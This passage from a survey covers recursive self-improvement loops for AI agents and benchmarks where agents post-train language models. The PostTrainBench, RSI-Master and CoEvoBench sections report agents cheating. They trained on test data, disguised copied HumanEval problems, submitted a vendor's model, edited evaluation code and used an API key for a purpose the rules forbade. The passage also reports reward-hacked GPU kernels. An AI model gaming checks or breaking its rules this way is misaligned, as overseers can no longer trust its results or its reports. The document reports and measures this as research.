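$$u = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

*u* covers the machine's whole future, so a rewrite that only speeds up the search for later rewrites can still qualify. The proof must also show that waiting for a better rewrite would not yield a higher *u*, because keeping the current code includes continuing the search. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the machine's assumptions and resources.

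Those assumptions are the practical obstacle. The machine needs axioms that describe its hardware, its program, its rewards and how its environment responds. For a coding agent, the axioms would have to cover how a language model with billions of weights reacts to a new prompt, and what kinds of bugs people will ask it to fix. Nobody can write these down in a form that supports useful proofs. There is also a limit in principle, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must therefore ignore some rewrites that would help.

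*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) noted that the Gödel machine was still unimplemented and proposed judging a self-change by its observed effect on performance. It also warned that the rewrites would be useless if the system's experience was too limited or deceptive. Later systems judge changes by benchmark scores, which are far easier to obtain than proofs but can be wrong. Benchmarks also usually measure only current performance, so an edit that makes an agent better at rewriting itself, but no better at its tasks, doesn't raise its score.

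### Where better coding stops helping

The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this problem by testing agents on coding. Agents modify themselves by writing code, so one that scores better should also be better at modifying itself. This is plausible, but it depends on the two skills being the same. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes poetry, which might get better at poetry without getting better at editing its own program.

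The premise is only partly true even for coding. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's score only weakly predicted how good its descendants would become. The Darwin Gödel Machine also cannot edit the step that reviews past failures and decides what the agent should change next. Better coding therefore helps the agent make the chosen change but does not improve how that change is chosen.

Hyperagents, first published in March 2026, makes this step editable. Its team was mostly at Meta, and it has the same first author as the Darwin Gödel Machine. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the tasks, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. The task agent starts as a single call to a language model. The meta agent has a command line, a file editor, the locations of the code and past results, and the number of iterations left. The language models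 stay frozen. In the main experiments, the rules for choosing parents and scoring candidates also stay fixed.

On the Polyglot coding benchmark, the median score across five runs rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full set. The final scores are close to the original Darwin Gödel Machine's (38.0% and 30.7%), so the editable procedure brought no visible advantage in coding.

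The other two tests cover areas where task skill and self-editing skill differ. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In robot reward design, it writes the reward function that a simulated four-legged robot trains on. The agent wrote rewards for walking forward during the search, and for raising the robot's body as high as possible in the final test. The table gives median test scores over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

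| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| The same, with instructions hand-written for each area | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
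| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents clearly beat the original system and both reduced versions, but its lead over the version with hand-written instructions is not statistically significant. So the loop roughly replaced the human work of adapting the Darwin Gödel Machine to each new area, which is useful in itself.

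The zeros in the paper review column exaggerate the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format. One run's stored notes on its results imply that about half the papers were accepted, so an agent that fixed the format and then guessed would score about 0.5. The real gain in judgment is therefore closer to 0.2 than to 0.7. The zeros also mean that the version with a fixed meta agent usually failed to make this basic format fix. The ablation shows that evolved meta agents are more competent than a very simple starting one, but not that they would beat a good human-made one.

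### Moving the improver to a new task

Zhang and colleagues also tested the meta agents directly. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. They then froze the meta agent, let it produce up to 50 new task agents, and measured the gain from the initial task agent *A* to the best new one:

$$\text{imp@}50 = \text{score}(\text{best new task agent}) - \text{score}(A)$$

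Because the meta agent could not change during the test, this measures how good an improver it already was.

| Parts taken from the earlier runs | imp@50 on maths grading |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

This is some of the clearest evidence that a loop can produce a better improver. Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent, which worked on a task it had never seen. Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine with hand-written instructions gained nothing in the same test. The evolved meta agents had added code to track scores across generations and a memory for lessons from earlier attempts. In one stored note, an agent wrote that one version was too harsh on papers and another was more balanced but less accurate, and that it planned to combine them.

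Part of the gain is formatting, because the initial task agent again scored zero due to its output format. The advantage also shrank in a longer test in which the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 iterations, runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

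Starting from a strong human-made grader and a transferred meta agent, the loop also raised the grader's accuracy on the full grading benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

### AIDE²: a research agent as the thing improved

Hyperagents starts from an almost empty program, so many easy improvements are available. AIDE², which Weco AI published in September 2026, starts from a working research agent and compares the results with those of a product Weco's engineers had developed over two years. AIDE² has two loops.

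In the inner loop, a research agent *a* works on a task *t*, such as training a model to score well on a dataset. The agent starts from the task's existing code, *x*₀, and proposes one new version after another:

$$x_i = a\left(x_{<i},\ r_t^{\text{pub}}(x_{<i})\right)$$

Here *x*<sub>&lt;i</sub> stands for all the earlier versions, and *r*<sup>pub</sup> gives the public scores that the agent can see. The agent continues until it has spent a fixed number of dollars, which covers both the language model and the cost of running the code. It then submits one version, x̂ₜ. The system scores this on private data and averages over the *T* tasks to get the agent's grade:

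$$g(a) = \frac{r_1^{\text{priv}}(\hat{x}_1) + \dots + r_T^{\text{priv}}(\hat{x}_T)}{T}$$

The outer loop does the same thing one level up. An outer agent, *a*<sup>out</sup>, reads the earlier research agents and their grades and writes a new one:

$$a_k = a^{\text{out}}\left(a_{<k},\ g(a_{<k})\right)$$

The best agent so far becomes the one that the outer agent edits next:

$$a_k^* = \underset{a \in a_{\le k}}{\arg\max}\ g(a)$$

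Every research agent gets the same budget for a task, so it can earn a higher grade only by spending that budget better. The private scores also affected which rewrites were kept. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the current best agent on the public scores but not on the private ones.

The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the research agents on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The tasks covered machine learning, contest-style optimization and harness design. Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's human-built agent. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

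The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If 100 agents were equally good and their grades differed only by luck, the best grade would still rise about four times after the first agent (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2). The number of acceptances in the two other runs is therefore consistent with chance, and even seven would not be very unusual. Tests on new benchmarks are needed to show whether the improvement was real.

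The human-built agent did all the editing in the outer loop, so this run shows a fixed optimizer improving an agent. Srikanth and colleagues call the run recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits.

### What the seven rewrites achieved

The starting agent, AIDE₀, always works on its highest-scoring solution and puts the full history of its attempts into many of its prompts. The final agent, AIDE₈₅, splits its effort among five broad strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. It usually picks a strategy with a standard rule that favours strategies that have done well or have been tried only a few times. Every five steps, it takes the best solution so far and continues it under a different strategy.

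Its prompts contain a short summary instead of the full history. If at least 15% of its attempts have crashed, the prompts also include up to three recurring error messages. By the end of a run, using the summary made prompts about 7 times shorter on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others, which left more money for experiments. Some of the new code had no effect. For example, one rule was meant to keep the agent from picking a solution with a lucky score, but when the researchers replayed it on later runs, it had never changed the agent's choice.

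Srikanth and colleagues tested four agents on benchmarks not used for selection. ALE-Bench contains optimization problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains machine learning competitions, and FML-Bench contains tasks in real research codebases. In the WeatherBench 2 task, the agent must improve a physics-based weather model, a kind of work the loop had never used. Higher is better in every column, and the uncertainties are one standard error.

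| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ (start) | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| AIDE₄₇ (after five rewrites) | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| AIDE₈₅ (after seven) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

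AIDE₈₅ beats the starting agent, AIDE₀, on all four benchmarks, and by several standard errors on three of them, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Its advantage over the human-built agent is clear only on ALE-Bench. The gaps on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench could be due to chance, and WeatherBench 2 is a single task with three runs per agent. On that task, both evolved agents found nearly the same solution every time, while the human-built agent came close to it at most once.

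Most of the gain came early. The last two accepted rewrites clearly helped only on ALE-Bench, although both had raised the grade.

The evolved harness also helped other models. On ALE-Bench, with $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the evolved harness, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the original one. On MLE-Bench, the evolved harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

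The researchers measured reward hacking by comparing how fast each agent's GPU kernels ran in isolation and in real training. They counted a kernel as a hack if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed in training or lost over half of its speedup there. The rate was 55% for AIDE₀, 39% for AIDE₄₇ and 32% for AIDE₈₅, against 39% for the human-built agent. With 38 cases, this is a fall from 21 hacks to 12, only three fewer than the human-built agent. One possible cause of the fall is that the loop added an instruction to every coding prompt to write solutions that generalize, with a reminder that private data will decide the score. The researchers did not test which rewrite was responsible.

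### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether an improved research agent is also better at improving agents, in an experiment they call the ignition test. They put AIDE₄₇ in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent that had discovered it. Both started by editing the same agent, AIDE₄₇, and each had three runs of 50 steps.

The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ in charge and 0.782 with the human-built agent. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while the human-built agent took about 40. But individual runs varied too much for the researchers to conclude that either agent was better, or even faster.

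With three runs per agent, the comparison could have detected only a very large difference. By the formula used earlier for comparing recipes, the true gap would have to be about 1.6 times the typical variation between runs. Detecting a gap as large as that variation would take eight runs per agent. If 50 steps take about four days, as in the main run, those 16 runs would need 64 days of running time, before any tests on new benchmarks.

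The test may also have failed to show a difference because there were few improvements left to find at this budget. The main run had already reached 0.778, close to both averages. Since AIDE₀ was not in the comparison, the test cannot show whether the five rewrites made the agent a better improver than it was at the start. It does show that AIDE₄₇ can do the job about as well as a product with two years of engineering behind it, a substantial result even without acceleration.

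Yang and Xu ran a similar test with a simulated robot arm. A frozen language model controls the arm, and the loop improves the rules and facts in the model's instructions. The loop writes those rules according to a separate "method text", which the system can also rewrite.

Their first attempt failed because the rewritten method texts filled up with advice about operating this particular robot, which belonged in the rules. The researchers then banned any mention of the robot's tools, parts or movements. Under this restriction, the system adopted a new method that passed 112 of 144 episodes, compared with 83 for the old one. But the old method had passed 117 in the first attempt with almost the same wording, so its score of 83 may just have been bad luck.

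To check, the researchers ran each method three more times from the start. On two sets of new tasks, the new method's agents passed 229 and 214 of 297 episodes, against 166 and 138 for the old method's. The gaps mostly reflect how many runs found any improvement at all, which was all three for the new method and one of three for the old. A test that treats each run as one data point gives *p* = 0.15 and *p* = 0.10. Even if every run of the new method had beaten every run of the old one, *p* would have been 0.05, because six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways. The new method also failed a safety condition set in advance, because one of its agents hit the table in two episodes and the old method's agents never did.

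### When the weights change too

In all these systems the language model stays the same, which limits how much a better harness can achieve. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, from Sakana AI and UC Berkeley, alternate between improving the harness's instructions and training the model. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, does the tasks, judges the results and proposes the changes. Each cycle has two stages:

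1. **Search for a workflow.** A workflow is a written plan for a team of copies of the model. It specifies each copy's role, instructions and expected output, and the order in which they work. For each research task, the model runs the current workflow, compares the result with the best one so far, and writes a new workflow based on its own feedback.
2. **Train on the results.** The model runs the best workflow for each task 18 times and compares the results in pairs. Supervised fine-tuning then uses the records of the top 15 runs, with the workflow removed from the opening prompt so that the model learns to organize the work without being told how.

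The newly trained model takes over all three jobs in the next cycle, so the optimizer itself is replaced, but the steps of the cycle and the training recipe stay fixed.

Lee and colleagues completed two cycles, starting with eight training tasks in finance, pharmacy and robotics. On three new tasks, two outside judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, preferred the first trained model to the original in 53.9% of comparisons, and the second in 69.9%. When the model was used as an evaluator, its agreement with these judges rose from 73% to 91% and then 93%, although it was trained only on records of doing tasks.

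The researchers also tested the model as an optimizer by having the original model carry out workflows written by itself and by the first trained model. The outside judges preferred the results of the trained model's workflows 64% of the time. Since the same model carried out both sets, the difference must come from the workflows. The trained model had also judged and tested its own workflows during the search, so the result measures the improved loop as a whole. Eight of the 12 tasks were in its training data, so it may have partly remembered good ways to organize them.

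On public benchmarks, much of the improvement came from the model finishing more tasks. In one test of machine learning research, the average score rose from 1.58 to 2.40 out of 10 over the two cycles, while the number of papers delivered rose from 31 to 50 out of 60. The average score of the delivered papers fell slightly, from 3.07 to 2.88. The same happened on a second research benchmark. Scores on two coding benchmarks also fell slightly, from 37.5% to 35.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 62.6% to 61.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The model became more reliable at completing long research tasks, but there is little evidence that it became better at research.

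### From a better agent to accelerating improvement

The argument that such loops will accelerate has five premises, and the evidence for them gets weaker from the first to the last.

1. **The loop keeps changes that are real improvements.** There is good evidence for this in the best-tested systems, including AIDE² and the Mendel Gödel Machine, which both improved on tasks outside the search. It is not automatic, however. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) found that when loops accepted every harness change with a higher validation score, an average of 45.59% of the accepted changes made the agent worse. A statistical test that adjusted how much evidence it required cut this to 2.78%.

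2. **The improved system is also better at making improvements.** The evidence is mixed. The transferred meta agents and the workflow test support this premise, while the ignition test and the robot study could not settle it. Better task performance alone seems to be a poor guide, since transferring only the task agent in Hyperagents brought little benefit.

3. **The improved system takes over the work of improvement.** This is a design choice, and several systems already make it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and Lee and colleagues' loop all do so. The main run of AIDE² did not.

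4. **The advantage repeats, so that each new improver is better than the last.** There is very little evidence for this. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the second cycle's model beat the first's in 60.8% of comparisons, a larger margin than the first model's 53.9% over the original. But with 30 pairs of results, each figure could have a standard error of up to 9 points. In the robot study, the system adopted one new method and then rejected the next.

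5. **The gains do not shrink as the easy improvements run out.** None of these experiments shows this.

The last premise separates recursive improvement from accelerating improvement. Suppose that the first generation gains *G*, and that each later generation gains *q* times as much as the one before. After *n* generations, the total gain is

$$G\,\frac{1 - q^n}{1 - q}$$

If *q* is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2*G*. If better improvers raise *q* to 0.8, the limit rises to 5*G*, but progress still slows. The gains grow each generation only if *q* is above 1. A loop can therefore satisfy the first four premises and still level off.

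The existing loops show signs of levelling off, and better improvers mainly saved time in these experiments. The robot agents gained most from their first one or two accepted changes. In Hyperagents, a better starting point mattered much less after 200 iterations than after 50. Lee and colleagues found that a stronger optimizer reached good workflows sooner, but the original model eventually reached them for 11 of 12 tasks.

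Some of this levelling off may come from the tests rather than a lack of possible improvements. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), which announces the Red Queen Gödel Machine, explains that progress slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything a fixed evaluator can distinguish. Harder tests could reveal further gains. Frozen language models also limit progress, and a loop can remove that limit only by training new models.

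## Post-training as a task for autonomous agents

When a loop trains new models, each candidate can take hours to produce, and it can build on an earlier candidate's weights as well as its recipe. In 2026 several groups tested agents on this work by giving them a base model, some GPUs and a deadline, then measuring how good the resulting model was.

### The task and why it is hard

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, define the task as a search over recipes. At step *t* the researcher agent chooses a recipe *rₜ*, which here includes the checkpoint to start from. Running it produces a new checkpoint:

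$$M_t = \text{Exec}(r_t)$$

An evaluation then returns a list of scores, one for each benchmark:

$$\hat{p}_t = \text{Eval}(M_t;\ \xi_t)$$

Here ξₜ stands for chance, such as which answers the model happened to give. The checkpoint joins a pool of earlier ones, and any later recipe may start from anything in the pool:

$$\mathcal{P}_t = \mathcal{P}_{t-1} \cup \{M_t\}$$

At the start, the pool holds only the base model. One recipe might fine-tune that model on worked solutions, a second might apply reinforcement learning to the result, and a third might merge the two resulting checkpoints. The goal is to find the checkpoint in the final pool with the highest true capability, *c*(*M*). The agent observes only the noisy scores, never *c*(*M*) itself.

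Feedback is slow because the agent has to wait for both training and evaluation. The stages of post-training also minimise different losses on different scales, so they have no common measure like val_bpb in Karpathy's loop.

The effect of a recipe also depends on the training that preceded it. A dataset that helps a base model may do nothing for a checkpoint that has already learned the same skill, so interpreting a score requires knowing the checkpoint's full training history.

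Finally, a recipe can raise maths scores by five points and lower coding scores by three, and there is no formula for deciding whether that is progress. This is less of a problem for base models than one might expect. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon et al., 2026) found that post-training base models produced moderate to large gains in maths and logic, with low to moderate forgetting overall. Merging models did not reliably prevent this forgetting.

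### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) introduced the standard benchmark for this ability. It pairs each of four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) with each of seven tests. For each of the 28 pairs, the agent has ten hours on one H100 GPU to train the model for the test. It has internet access but no starter code or training data. Running all 28 pairs once costs up to $840 for the GPU, plus $600–750 in model fees for an expensive agent such as Claude Opus 4.6.

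The overall score is a weighted average. The weight of test *i* is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{instruct}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

where *s*<sup>instruct</sup> is the average score of the vendors' own post-trained versions of the four models and *s*<sup>base</sup> is that of the base models. With these weights, closing the whole gap on any one test adds the same amount to the overall score, about 6.2 points. The table compares the best agent at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, with the vendors' models and with two ways of testing the base models.

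| Test | Weight | Base model | Base model with examples in the prompt | Opus 4.6 | Vendors' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 23% | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22% | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 18% | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 11% | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 9% | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
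| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 9% | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 7% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Weighted average | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the vendors' models. Much of that gain came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test, the models it trained rose from 8.5% to 25.5%, about the 25% expected from random guessing. That rise accounts for about a quarter of the overall gain.

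The fourth column supports the same point. A base model that sees a few examples in its prompt reaches 18.1% without post-training. Opus 4.6's lead of 5.1 points over this baseline comes entirely from function calling. Its trained models did slightly worse than the baseline on the other six tests combined, partly because of penalties for cheating.

Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reached 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, reached 17.1%. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach around 30% fairly easily, through better formatting and instruction-following alone. They think further gains will be harder and will require distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning or new methods.

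All of the agents relied on supervised fine-tuning and mostly varied the data and settings. Only Claude models used reinforcement learning, always as a second stage, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of its tasks. Many agents also stopped early. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three hours, though Opus 4.5 gained little after the fifth hour.

On a few narrow targets, agents trained models that scored higher than the vendors' own versions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark where Google's version scores 67%. Google was training a general assistant, while the agent trained only for function calling. The agent also trained on BFCL's test data in several other runs, so its best result on that benchmark should be checked more carefully than most.

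Agents may run the target test as often as they like before submitting, so the final scores are partly development scores. In one published log, Opus 4.5 tested successive models on 150 HumanEval problems and kept the best, so its final score can include some luck.

### How agents cheated

The rules forbid training on test data, submitting a different model and changing the evaluation code. A language model checks each run's code and data for violations, and flagged runs receive the base model's score. In one round of audits, it flagged contaminated data 23 times across five agents.

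Some cases were blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit to the test. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training after repeated failures and submitted the vendor's finished model. In early trials, before the researchers tightened the prompt, a Codex agent edited the evaluation code to raise its score.

Other cases were better hidden. Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names. It also studied which BFCL questions its model got wrong and generated training examples aimed at those failures. GPT-5.1 Codex Max's use of BFCL test questions may have been a mistake, because the public dataset stores them in a subset labelled "train".

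An agent can stop following a rule during a long session, as one violation shows. The agents had an OpenAI key that they were allowed to use only for grading. Two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it could not use the key to generate training data. At about the seventh hour, after several failed attempts at training, it used the key for that purpose without mentioning the rule again. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context. The benchmark has since added a separate judge for such cases, and *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) cites the judge's September 2026 rules.

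The evidence is thin for the link that Rank and colleagues see between capability and cheating. Opus 4.6 was the best agent and was flagged most often, with 12 flags in 84 runs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall and had no flags, while the much weaker Kimi K2.5 cheated on four different tests.

### What specialised systems add to a plain agent

The agents above are general coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. Several groups have built systems around these agents to help them run longer searches or avoid common mistakes.

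| System | Main addition | Test | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locus | Parallel search over several days | RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks | Above human experts | Human experts with the same resources |
| AutoTrainess | Fixed procedures for each stage of the work | PostTrainBench | 26.9 | 23.2 for plain Codex |
| RSI-Master | Restricted actions, parallel workers and independent reviewers | PostTrainBench tests, Qwen3-4B only | 54.5 | 46.5 for a team of Kimi agents |
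| EvoTrainer | Diagnostic tools that change during the search | 77 software repair tasks | 38.2% | 33.8% for a recipe by human engineers |

The scores in different rows are not comparable, even between the two systems that used PostTrainBench.

**Locus** mainly extends how long an agent can work productively. Intology (2025), which built Locus, announced it as the first AI system to outperform human experts at AI research and development. RE-Bench tasks typically take an expert several days, and Locus continued to benefit from extra time at that scale. It has also done post-training, where it trained a separate model for each benchmark. Zhou and colleagues count it among the earlier systems that matched a vendor's model under easier conditions like this.

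***AutoTrainess*** adds human experience in the form of procedures. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) saw plain agents use the wrong chat template or pack training sequences incorrectly, so their system prescribes how to plan an experiment, check the data, train, evaluate and keep a log. It also prevents the agent from switching to another training framework when something breaks.

The gain of 3.7 points with GPT-5.4 is modest, given that repeated runs of that model had a standard deviation of 2.4 points in Rank and colleagues' tests. But AutoTrainess also helped in the other two combinations of model and harness that Yu and colleagues tried. The weakest combination, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rose from 12.1 to 19.6, so the procedures seem to help weaker agents most.

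*RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses agents' cheating and their habit of settling on one strategy too early. Its agents can act only through a fixed set of logged commands, called the Experiment OS. A main agent assigns research directions to parallel workers. Separate reviewers then compare the workers' claims with the raw records, and the main agent uses the reviewers' reports to decide whether to continue, check or change a direction.

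Its average of 54.5 is more than twice Opus 4.6's score on PostTrainBench, but the two numbers measure different things. Du and colleagues used only Qwen3-4B, one of the stronger base models, and took a plain average of the seven tests. PostTrainBench's weights would lower the score to about 47. Their base model also scored 64% on BFCL before any training, compared with an average of 1.5% for base models in the original benchmark, so the test conditions must differ as well. The vendor's version of the model averaged 66.5 in the same set-up.

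In the same experiments, which ran every system on the model Kimi K3, AutoTrainess averaged 30.8, well below plain Claude Code at 43.7. Its procedures had helped GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, but they apparently held this stronger agent back or suited the new conditions badly.

It is also hard to tell which part of RSI-Master matters. Removing the Experiment OS, the parallel workers or the reviewers lowered the average to between 44.7 and 46.7, about the level of a plain agent. Yet Claude Code with only the Experiment OS added reached 51.3. Either the parts interact in unexpected ways or the scores vary by several points from run to run.

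The effect on cheating is clearer. With the Experiment OS, the share of experiments with a violation fell from 32.9% to 10.5% for Codex and from 8.2% to 4.7% for Claude Code. RSI-Master had no violations. However, definitions of cheating differ. RSI-Master's reviewers read detailed test outputs and recommend what to try next, though they withhold the questions and answers from the other agents. AutoTrainess requires its agent to study 15 test questions with their correct answers after each evaluation. Both practices resemble one that Rank and colleagues flagged, in which Opus 4.6 built training data around its model's failures on BFCL.

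In another experiment, RSI-Master post-trained a 35-billion-parameter model. The resulting model scored higher than the vendor's version on the coding test LiveCodeBench (41.2 against 37.4) but lower on AIME 2026 (73.3 against 83.3).

**EvoTrainer** changes how the agent interprets its results. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTrainer*, let Claude Sonnet 4.6 run reinforcement learning experiments and write new analysis tools when the existing ones could not explain an outcome. For software repair, the reward for each attempt ended up as

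$$r = 1.0\,\text{CR} + 0.1\,\text{IF} + 0.1\,\text{SBE} + 0.15\,\text{ETT}$$

CR is 1 if the repair passes hidden tests, and IF measures how well the model followed instructions. SBE rewards searching the code before editing it, and ETT rewards running tests after an edit. An earlier version gave SBE and ETT the same weight of 0.1, which produced many ties because doing only one earned as much as doing only the other. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts whose rewards are all equal. The agent found the ties by measuring the spread of rewards; the average score would not have revealed them. It later reused a tool for filtering out such groups in maths and coding.

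Without reinforcement learning, the model solved 30.2% of the repair tasks. The human recipe raised this to 33.8% and EvoTrainer to 38.2%. EvoTrainer's lead is only three or four tasks out of 77, from one training seed, so it is safer to say that it matched the human recipe. EvoTrainer was also less autonomous than the other systems, since humans approved every training run and confirmed which versions to keep.

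Newer work trains the researcher agent itself. *RSI-Prime* (2026) reports that its system and RSI-Dojo both collect records of post-training experiments, filter them and fine-tune an agent on the filtered records. Unlike EvoTrainer, these systems also update the weights of the model that runs the experiments.

### Improving weights and harness together

All of these tests hold the trained model's harness fixed. When a model works as an agent, a developer would normally improve both the model and its harness, and Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *CoEvoBench* to test how well agents can do this. A researcher agent receives a base model and a crude harness, and may change either. It has 24 hours, four H20 GPUs and $100 to spend on training data from a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B.

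The five areas are software repair, terminal work, using apps, telecom customer service, and function calling with memory. The tasks in each area are split into three sets. The agent sees everything about the first set but only its scores on the second, and the final result depends on the third. In one run, the agent chose which system to submit using its scores on the second set. That system solved 42 of 51 tasks in the second set but only 22 of 51 in the third.

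The table shows results for the larger of two base models, Qwen3.5-9B, with three runs per area. The starting system averaged 1.1%, and a reference system that combined the vendor's post-trained model with a good harness averaged 37.4%.

| Researcher agent's model | Average score | Harness edits per run | Training jobs per run | Runs with confirmed cheating (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 7.9% | 10.4 | 6.9 | 7 |
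| Qwen3.8-max | 9.4% | 24.4 | 3.9 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 12.2% | 21.8 | 3.4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.2% | 29.9 | 2.7 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.2% | 28.1 | 2.0 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra closed 83% of the gap to the reference system. The two strongest agents cheated least, the opposite of what Rank and colleagues suspected. When cheating is confirmed, the score comes from the submitted harness with the original base weights, which lowers the weaker agents' averages somewhat.

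Most of the improvement came from the harness. Across the 53 systems with no cheating, the new harnesses raised the average from 1.2% to 16.9%, and the trained weights raised it only to 21.8%. The vendor's post-trained model averaged 33.9% in the same harnesses, so better weights could have raised scores much further, but the agents mostly failed to produce them. In all six of its coding runs, Astra trained models, found each of them worse than the base model and submitted the base model instead. No agent used reinforcement learning, although the benchmark supports it.

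Training contributed more in function calling, where it supplied over 80% of the gain. Its value also depended on the harness. In one of Astra's runs with apps, newly trained weights solved five more tasks than the base model, but after a change to the harness, the same weights solved four fewer than the base model. After retraining on records from the new harness, they solved four more.

Progress slowed early here too. In runs that improved at all, the first candidate typically delivered about three quarters of the total gain. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to judgment and contrast Astra with Qwen3.8-max. In one terminal-work run, Qwen3.8-max found that its trained model was no better than the base model, attributed this to a lack of data, and trained again on a larger set. Astra dropped training after a single bad comparison. Their final scores were nearly the same, so stopping early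 saved effort in that case but didn't produce a better system. A simpler explanation for the slowdown is that the starting harnesses were deliberately poor, so the first candidate had some very large improvements available.

### Specialists, generalists and teachers

PostTrainBench asks for a specialist, a model trained for one test. A vendor releases a generalist, a single model for every use. Suppose that checkpoint *M* scores *sᵢ*(*M*) on test *i*, and that there are *K* tests. Then

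$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \max_M s_i(M)\ \ge\ \max_M \frac{1}{K}\sum_i s_i(M)$$

The left side is the average for the best specialists, and the right side is the average for the best generalist. If one checkpoint scores 80 in maths and 40 in coding, and another scores 50 and 70, the specialists average 75, but each checkpoint alone averages 60. Comparing an average over specialists with a vendor's generalist therefore favours the agent. However, the vendors used thousands of GPU-hours, while the agents on PostTrainBench had ten for each model.

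A specialist model's score also gives little information about the abilities it has lost. The Gemma model that reached 89% on function calling may be useless for conversation, and the benchmark would not penalise that. Athanor sets agents the harder task of producing one model for six kinds of test, then checks that model on questions the agents never see.

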